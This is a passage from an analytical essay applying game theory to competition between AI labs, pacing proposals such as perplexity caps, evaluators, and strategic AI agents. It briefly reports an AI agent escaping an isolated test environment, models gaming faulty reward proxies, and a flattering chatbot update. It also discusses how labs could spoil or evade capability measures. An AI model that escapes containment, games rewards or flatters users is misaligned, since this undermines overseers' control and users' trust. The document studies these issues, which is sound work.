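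A mediator can support cooperation that harms others as well as cooperation that helps everyone. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion. For example, two sellers could form a cartel by delegating their prices to a mediator that charges a high price as long as both stay and a low one if either leaves.

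## Competing labs and limits on the pace of development

The companies that develop the most advanced models, often called labs, compete for customers, investors and staff. Thorough safety testing takes time, and a lab that skips it can release its model first. Labs want to lead, users want better models soon, and governments want safe products without losing the industry to another country. If every lab hurries, an accident may also hurt people who have never used a chatbot. Some agreements between competitors could protect the public, unlike a cartel, which benefits its members at their customers' expense.

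### Two versions of the testing game

Suppose two labs each choose between full safety testing and early release. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A releases early** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Releasing early gives each lab a higher payoff whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that an untested model may cause an accident that turns the public against all AI companies, and that this risk cuts the payoff from releasing early alone from 10 to 7. A now does better by testing if B tests (8 rather than 7), but still does better by releasing early if B does (4 rather than 2). Both labs testing and both releasing early are therefore equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

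The equilibrium the labs reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) to A and early release is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so testing is better for A if *p* is above 2/3. If the accident risk also cut the payoff for testing alone from 2 to 1, *p* would have to be above 3/4.

Labs in the prisoner's dilemma need a penalty for skipping tests, while labs in the stag hunt only need assurance that the others are testing. It is hard to tell from public statements which game the labs are in, because in both games each lab wants its competitors to test. Better evidence would be whether a lab still tests when it knows that its competitors are testing and that nobody would punish it for skipping tests.

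Two recent pauses are harder to interpret. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November. A lab in either game would not hold back alone if it expected the others to carry on. The two labs may have expected others to follow, feared an accident of their own enough to stop whatever the others did, or valued the good publicity.

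Researchers also disagree about which game describes the competition to build advanced AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence, arguing that racing brings risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

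*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second makes players deploy early as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. The stag hunt partly explains why. If B is going to release an untested model anyway, and a second untested model adds no further risk, then a worse accident lowers A's payoffs of 2 and 4 by the same amount, so A still releases early.

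### A race with several labs

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

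Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. It also adds *d* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which costs it *d*/*n* on average. In equilibrium the gain *dse*/μ equals this cost, so

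*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if that is smaller. Safety falls as *n* grows because each team is less likely to win and so to bear the cost of its own lower safety.

If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the strongest always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore does not try to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

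For μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capabilities | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. But if μ and *e* are both low, the race can be safer when teams know all the capabilities than when each knows only its own.

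Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, while real labs release a new AI system every few months and can learn from small accidents. The model also assumes that safety always slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the same model a promise by labs to share extremely large profits. Such a promise makes losing less painful, much as lower enmity does. In the table, halving enmity cuts the risk for five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%.

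### When users and regulators respond

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while unsafe ones bear the risk of an accident themselves. Who bears the risk and who imposes the cost both make a difference to the testing game.

In the first version of the game, releasing early alone is worth 10. If an untested model has a 30% chance of an accident, and an accident lowers the payoff of the lab responsible by 10 because users leave for the careful lab, releasing early alone is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 on average. But if both labs release early, users have no careful lab to go to, and each lab still gets 4. Users' reactions therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the bad outcome, where both labs release early, is still an equilibrium.

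A regulator can fine a lab that causes a disaster 10, regardless of what the other lab did. If both labs release early, each then gets 4 − 3 = 1, while a lab that tested instead would get 2. Testing is now the best response whatever the other lab does. A later fine doesn't help with a disaster so large that the lab can't pay or nobody is left to collect, so for those risks the regulator would have to penalise labs for skipping the tests.

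### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Constantin. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law that would require labs to assess risks and admit outside testers, with some evaluators working inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

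Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The testing game doesn't rule this out, because a rule can make every lab safer and also keep out new competitors. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a lab with billions in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up with $60 million would spend most of its money on it. The details of the rules matter more than the motives behind them, above all whether they exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier.

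Labs that try to reassure one another also face a legal problem. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). For subscribers, slower improvement at the same price resembles a price rise. In a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to test if the others do, promises would let labs settle on testing, but a court would look for the same sort of promises as evidence in a cartel case.

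Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since labs would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

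*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that Congress had by early December, none of them law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, so a lab that skipped tests could lose the reward for being first. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but that alone wouldn't stop a lab from using an unapproved model internally to build its successor. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which works like the fine above. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which would give labs a reason to hurry before then.

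### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In a stag hunt, where each lab would comply if it expected the others to, labs might not need a penalty, but they would almost certainly need a way to check compliance.

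They chose perplexity as the yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict a very large amount of text. This happens in pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

To measure perplexity, a lab gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, or loss, is

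*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of tokens, and perplexity is *e* to the power *L* (here *e* is the usual constant 2.718). A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

OpenAI measured its models on its internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the figures. The last column converts them into typical probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

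| Log-perplexity | Model or stage | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68–0.70 | Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | About 50% |

The measure in the table is appealing because it falls steadily while ordinary benchmarks saturate. But nobody could have used it to predict that groundbreaking mathematics would arrive at 0.76, so a regulator who sets a limit at 0.72 doesn't know which abilities that permits.

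### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. His first objection is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal gives his figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

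| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan also objects to a cap because of how labs would respond. He thinks a lab could easily worsen its loss without weakening the model. He also expects a cap to push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones, which reward a proxy that the model learns to game, contributed to some recent incidents.

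The figures show that loss alone is a poor measure of a finished model, but they don't show that a cap would have no effect, because they come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pretraining is now improving quickly again, and a cap set now would stop that progress.

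### How labs would respond to a cap

Suppose a lab has 100 units of effort to divide between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and each adds capability equal to 10 times the square root of the effort spent on it. The lab does best with 50 units on each, for a total capability of about 141. A cap then limits pretraining to 25 units. The lab will move the spare 25 units to reinforcement learning, so capability falls by only 3%, compared with 15% if reinforcement learning stayed at 50 units.

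The cap on pretraining works better if reinforcement learning needs a strong pretrained model to build on. For example, if capability were proportional to the square root of pretraining effort multiplied by reinforcement learning effort, the same cap would lower capability by 13% even after the lab moved effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are unsure how much reinforcement learning depends on pretraining in this way. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still smarter AI under the cap.

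Labs could also tamper with the measure. A lab under a perplexity cap wants a bad score, which is much easier to get than the high score developers want when they tune a model to a public test. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but a change in how the model splits text into tokens looks less suspicious. If a model gives each token a probability of 1/2, its log-perplexity is 0.69. If the lab then merges the tokens in pairs, each pair has a probability of 1/4 and the log-perplexity rises to 1.39, although the model predicts the text exactly as well as before.

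Measuring loss per character removes this trick, just as charging by the character removed the reason to split "Damascus" into more tokens. But it wouldn't stop a lab from adding training data that spoils the score or from training the model to do something other than predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any abilities the lab has hidden.

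Meanwhile, competitors below the cap can catch up with the leader. In the race model this is dangerous, because a leader whose competitors know its strength is only as careful as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If it waits at the cap until its lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.2 when the race resumes, unless the rules require a higher one.

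Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a cap on results also leaves labs free to find better methods. Those methods accumulate unused, and a thief or a lab that breaks the agreement could exploit them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap, because the benefit of the time gained may outweigh the harm from the later jump, and a flawed standard can improve. They would prefer to limit progress in pretraining methods as well.

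### Compute limits, waiting periods and resident evaluators

Other limits invite different responses and leave different things in reserve:

| Limit | How a lab might get round it | What builds up in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cap | Spoil the score or shift to reinforcement learning | Unused training methods |
| Limit on computing power | Relabel the work | Computing power that can return to capabilities |
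| Waiting period | Present one large advance as several small ones | Models stronger than those in use |

A limit on the computing power used in a single training run is easy to state but becomes less effective as training methods improve. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would have stopped few of them. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting all the computing power a lab uses to improve capabilities. This would also slow the search for better methods, to the extent that the search requires large experiments.

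The lab then has a reason to call its capabilities work safety research or product development. Counting all the lab's work would prevent this, but would also stop the lab from using its remaining computing power for extra safety research. Westover and Sheffield exempt some kinds of work, but would rather count too much than too little in doubtful cases.

A waiting period such as Amodei's aims to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. It may delay the next model by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build the next model with its old one and 120 days with its new one. If it has to wait 90 days before using the new one, it does half the work with the old model during the wait and the rest with the new model in 60 days. The total is 150 days, 30 more than without the wait. The lab also loses little by testing the new model during the wait, because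 it can't yet use that model for research.

Someone has to check all these limits, and an outsider can't inspect a model that a lab hasn't released. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators based at a lab monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power.

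Evaluators could also ease the conflict between openness and secrecy by confirming that a lab has kept to a limit without revealing how close it came. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where it stands, and in the race model, knowing where rivals stand usually raises the risk.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take a lot on trust, but they know how much because METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

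In the stag hunt, even an imperfect evaluator could persuade a lab to test. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to test or skip, and an evaluator who is right four times in five reports that B tests. A is then 80% sure that B tests, which is above the two-thirds it needs, so it tests too. An evaluator who is right only three times in five would leave A 60% sure, and A would release early. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect report wouldn't persuade A to test, because A does best by releasing early while B tests. Evaluators would then have to report to someone who can punish a lab that skips testing.

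## How far equilibrium predictions can be trusted

An equilibrium prediction can fail because the parties never reach the equilibrium, or because real people and programs don't respond like the players in the model. There may also be several equilibria, and the theory may not determine which one occurs.

### Reaching an equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding one. If a computer can't find an equilibrium efficiently, it seems optimistic to expect a market to reach one.

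The same difficulty affects institutions that retrain their models. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a journey time, then uses the observed time as its next forecast. Long forecasts keep drivers away, so the journey takes 60 minutes minus half the forecast. A forecast of 60 minutes produces a journey of 30, a forecast of 30 produces 45, and further retraining settles at 40, where the forecast is correct. If drivers respond more strongly, and the journey takes 60 minutes minus 1.1 times the forecast, a forecast of 30 produces successive journey times of 27, 30.3 and 26.7 minutes, and the swings keep growing. A correct forecast still exists, at about 28.6 minutes, and engineers could find it by raising the forecast when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high, in smaller and smaller steps.

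Finding a stable model is easy when it has one parameter, but a model may have thousands that affect one another. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem on retraining guarantees convergence when the quantity εβ/γ is below 1. It is 0.5 in the first version of the example and 1.1 in the second. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that once this quantity exceeds 1 by more than a small margin, which depends on the precision required, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. This is true even if the loss is a squared error and people's responses are linear, as they are here. A method that learns only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

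These are worst-case results, so a particular lender's model may still settle down. But *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) recounts a proof that there is a game in which no learning process of a broad kind converges to exactly the Nash equilibria. Economists' common reply to worst-case results, which the paper sums up as "despite all, the players will eventually get there", therefore can't be true in general. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) extends the impossibility to approximate equilibria and cites numerical studies in which chaotic play is typical.

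*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) is more encouraging. It considers games with many players, each with few choices, who switch to a best response but sometimes keep their current choice. Their play almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. But that fraction is calculated over all possible games, and the games that firms play are not a random sample of these. Some games between firms, such as the benchmark game where two developers keep overtaking each other, have no pure equilibrium.

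### What learning does guarantee

The restaurant that phones one sitting and the agent that hoards tables in one are playing a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Suppose they take turns to switch to their best response:

| Day | Restaurant phones | Agent hoards | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | Early | Restaurant |
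| 2 | Early | Late | Agent |
| 3 | Late | Late | Restaurant |
| 4 | Late | Early | Agent |

Day 5 is the same as day 1, so the cycle repeats forever, and each side wins half the time. Neither could have done better against the other's moves by making the same choice every day. For example, if the restaurant had always phoned the early sitting, it would still have won half the time against the same hoarding. Neither side therefore has any regret, in the sense used for pricing algorithms, but they are not in equilibrium on any day. Either could win every day by noticing the pattern.

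If every player in a game learns without regret, the record of their play always approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a lottery over combinations of choices in which no player would gain, on average, by committing beforehand to one fixed choice. The record approaches it because having no regret means that no fixed choice would have done better against that record.

The guarantee is weak because many of the lotteries it allows are nothing like a Nash equilibrium. The easier of the two pricing audits tested for this kind of regret, and two sellers could pass it while keeping prices high.

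In some games, having no regret is enough to bring players close to the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma between booking agents, hoarding earns 1 more whatever the other agent does, so every evening of honest booking adds 1 to an agent's regret. An agent without regret must therefore hoard almost every evening. The same reasoning applies to the two roads. If a tenth of the drivers take the long road, each of them would have saved 6 minutes on the narrow one, so drivers without regret nearly all end up on the narrow road. These predictions are more reliable than the one about clickbait, which requires creators to randomise over quality in exactly the right proportions.

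### Applicants who don't calculate exactly

The screening example assumed that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. If they did, everyone who faked a score would land exactly on the cutoff, leaving a gap just below it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out that real data often don't show this pattern. In US data from 2003, credit scores were spread smoothly from 300 to 850, although 620 was a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get, but the unrounded ratings don't bunch at the rounding thresholds.

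In a field experiment in Kenya, people earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction.

People who know the rule and control the result can, however, respond exactly. Scores on New York's high school exit exams bunched at the pass marks while teachers could nudge their own pupils' scores up to a pass, and the bunching stopped after a reform of the marking in 2012. Applicants with AI tools may come closer to those teachers' position than the people in these older studies, because they can check any number of drafts against a known rule.

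Imperfect responses change the theory's conclusions as well as the shape of the data. In the screening example, every cutoff from 70 to 80 stayed the same after retraining. Suppose instead that 10% of applicants never fake. When the cutoff has climbed to about 70, the institution sees honest applicants with scores between 60 and 70, about 1% of the total, all qualified and all rejected. It lowers the cutoff to 60, which seems to correct these mistakes without causing new ones. But the other applicants then fake only as far as 60, and the cutoff starts to climb again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable cutoff exists if any share of applicants, however small, never fakes while the rest respond perfectly.

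An institution that plans for more faking than there is will also set its cutoff too high. A cutoff of 80 was best when everyone was willing to fake. If 60% of applicants never fake, 12% of all decisions at that cutoff are wrong, because the institution rejects honest applicants who score between 60 and 80. Lowering the cutoff to 60 reduces the errors to 8%, and no qualified applicant has to fake. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, across a broad class of possible applicant responses, assuming that applicants respond perfectly leads to the highest cutoff and the heaviest burden on qualified people.

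Under their alternative, noisy response, each applicant aims for the cutoff plus a random error. With a cutoff of 70, one applicant might aim for 66 and fail, while another aims for 73 and wastes three points of effort. This removes the sudden jump at the cutoff. At least one cutoff then remains stable under small adjustments, even if some applicants never fake, and the best cutoff is lower than it would be if applicants responded perfectly. The institution can estimate the size of the errors by asking people what they think the rule is.

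The model relies on applicants making independent mistakes. If thousands of them take advice from the same chatbot, they may all aim for the same wrong score, and the jump would return in a different place.

### Language models as players

Earlier evidence on whether language models play as equilibrium theory predicts was mixed, according to *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026). Models often departed from equilibrium play, and small changes in wording could change what they did.

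Kang proves that agents can still approach a Nash equilibrium in a game that repeats forever. Each agent keeps a list of guesses about the other's strategy and updates their probabilities after every round. It then draws one guess according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, acting on a single guess lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two draws would differ. With two guesses, that probability is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 when they are held at 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they are held at 99% and 1%. As evidence accumulates, the agents' play comes close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game.

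The conditions are demanding. Each agent's list of guesses about the other's strategy must include the true one, and experience must eventually rule out every guess that would lead the agent to play differently. The proof also excludes games like rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. It applies to the long run and doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games of at least 200 rounds. The copies chose moves directly, predicted each other's next move and responded to it, or followed the full procedure of guessing a strategy and planning ahead. The table shows how often their play near the end matched an equilibrium.

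| Test | Direct choice | Predicting the next move | Guessing a strategy and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative equilibrium | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same, with payoffs learned from noisy results | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The top row is an easy test because it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. For the other two rows, the instructions described the cooperative strategy and told each copy to expect it from the other. The planning procedure also chose from a prepared list of strategies. The experiment shows that a model with this help can carry out a long-term plan, but not that agents from different companies would find the same plan by themselves.

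Shadarevian and colleagues generated card games to test strategic skill without relying on games a model may have memorised. They worked out the equilibrium of 27 games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models broke even, within the margin of error, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. Of GPT-6 Astra's decisions that could be scored, 99.1% were best responses to the equilibrium strategy.

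But a player can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one. In matching pennies, a player who always chooses the early sitting breaks even against a fair coin but loses every time to someone who notices the habit. The models rarely randomised as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. This predictability did little harm in these games. If the best models had made all their other moves as the equilibrium requires, an opponent who exploited it would have gained only about 0.06 chips a deal. The players also had no memory between deals, so none could learn another's habits. Predictability could do more harm in a market where the same agents meet every day.

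Models also respond better when they are given their opponent's strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues had five models play against programs that followed a fixed strategy. All five played with a full description of the strategy, and three also played without it. On a scale from the worst response (0) to the best (1), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 1 with the description and 0.71 without it. Frontier models are thus good at calculating a best response but worse at working out what the other players are doing. All of these games had two players with opposed interests, whereas most cases in the preceding sections have more players, whose interests partly coincide.

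### Which equilibrium occurs

In the stag hunt between two labs, each lab tested only if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to test, or more than three-quarters likely if testing alone had a lower payoff. These thresholds mark the edge of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which play leads to that equilibrium. If each lab puts the chance at 70%, both test under the original payoffs, but both release early when the payoff for testing alone is lower, and their combined payoff falls from 16 to 8.

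Trivedi and colleagues call the welfare lost in such a shift the equilibrium selection risk. Here it is 8. A new AI system can cause this loss without doing anything wrong, by changing what the other parties expect or earn. Going back may be difficult, because each lab would again need to be confident about the other.

Theorists can choose between equilibria by letting players make occasional random mistakes and seeing where play spends most of its time as mistakes become rarer. That equilibrium is called stochastically stable. If many labs play the stag hunt with the two-thirds threshold, about a third of them would have to skip tests by mistake to upset the equilibrium in which all test, but about two-thirds would have to test by mistake to upset the one in which none do. The worse equilibrium is therefore more durable. But as Trivedi and colleagues note, the time needed to reach the stable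 equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Over any period that matters to a regulator, the labs' starting point may therefore predict their behaviour better than stochastic stability does.

### Systems that undermine themselves

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers invite such trouble by training systems as if the world would not respond to them. They define the train-test-deploy gap as

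gap = performance on historical data − performance once others have responded.

A system is self-undermining if a change that improves its performance before others respond worsens its performance after they respond. Suppose a booking agent estimates from old records that each spare booking is worth 1 to its diner. Once the agent is in use, restaurants respond with deposits and overbooking, which reduce the diner's benefit by n²/4, where n is the number of spare bookings.

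| Spare bookings | Score on old records | Score after restaurants respond | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Up to two spare bookings, training on the old records helps. Beyond that, each apparent improvement makes the agent worse.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a system undermines itself if other parties respond to it strongly enough and their responses harm it. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, which aren't always true. Drivers who fit safety features to get cheaper insurance change the insurer's data, but they also have fewer accidents. Whether a system undermines itself therefore has to be established case by case.

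Trivedi and colleagues reject the objection that adaptation is just a harder prediction problem, which more capable systems will solve. They argue that no historical data can show how people will react to something new, that people also react to the predictions, and that modelling others who are modelling you leads to an endless regress. They add that an open society wouldn't accept a system that used its forecasts to steer everyone, even if the forecasts were correct.

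This reply is only partly convincing. Predictions can be correct despite people's reactions, as the forecast of 40 minutes shows, and a platform that commits to a rule needs only a decent model of how others will respond. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if scale were enough, failures in strategic games should shrink as capability grows, and in the generated card games they largely did. The prisoner's dilemma gives a better answer, because both players can predict the outcome perfectly and still can't avoid it. The point about an open society is a judgement about what people should accept, so better forecasting wouldn't settle it.

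According to Trivedi and colleagues, selection favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly, can recognise and punish one another, and can react before much damage occurs. AI systems often deal anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. This weakens the objection that competition corrects itself because users and regulators will abandon systems that behave badly.

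The cases support this reply, with two qualifications. First, competition favoured candid chatbots in the example where enough users came to regret flattery and left, so it can work when the harm is visible. Second, repeated dealings between recognisable partners also let sellers keep prices high, so meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone else.

Trivedi and colleagues cite political polarisation, pricing algorithms and the Flash Crash, a sudden stock market plunge in 2010 in which automated trading played a part, in response to the objection that no disaster has occurred. They warn that by the time harm is undeniable, a technology may be too entrenched to change. The measured effects are smaller than these examples suggest. The five alternative feed rankings, for instance, had only a small effect on polarisation. The evidence on entrenchment is mixed. Turning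 off X's algorithm changed little, but OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update within days. This evidence gives more reason to watch for harm that is hard to reverse than to rebuild AI research on new foundations.

### Tests that respond

An ordinary benchmark gives every system the same questions, whatever the system does. Trivedi and colleagues propose dynamic evaluation, in which the other parties in the test adapt to the system. To test the booking agent this way, an examiner could put it in a simulated city and let the restaurants revise their rules every night. The examiner would then score how well diners eat after some months, instead of how many tables the agent secures on the first evening. Trivedi and colleagues compare several versions:

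| Method | Who or what adapts | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | AI agents that keep learning | Would real people respond in the same way? |
| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | Are there enough people, over a long enough time? |
| Adaptive attacks | Attackers who learn from each attempt | Do they resemble real attackers? |
| Prediction markets | Traders who bet on events the system affects | Do they have realistic incentives? |
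| Records of real use | Nobody; analysts reweight old data | Would people have behaved the same with another system? |

An examiner has to decide how the other parties learn, how far they reason about the system's reasoning, and which kind of equilibrium the score should describe. The examiner also has to make scores comparable between systems. Trivedi and colleagues judge that no existing method meets all of these requirements. In many tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, the other parties follow a script, and most adversarial testing still happens in a single round or batch.

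If the simulated city has several equilibria, the same agent could get a good score from one starting point and a bad score from another, so a single score would be misleading. The examiner would have to run the test from many starting points and publish the range of scores. Developers could also train against the simulated restaurants until their agents did well with those restaurants in particular, much as they tune models for a known benchmark, so the examiner would need to keep changing how the restaurants learn.
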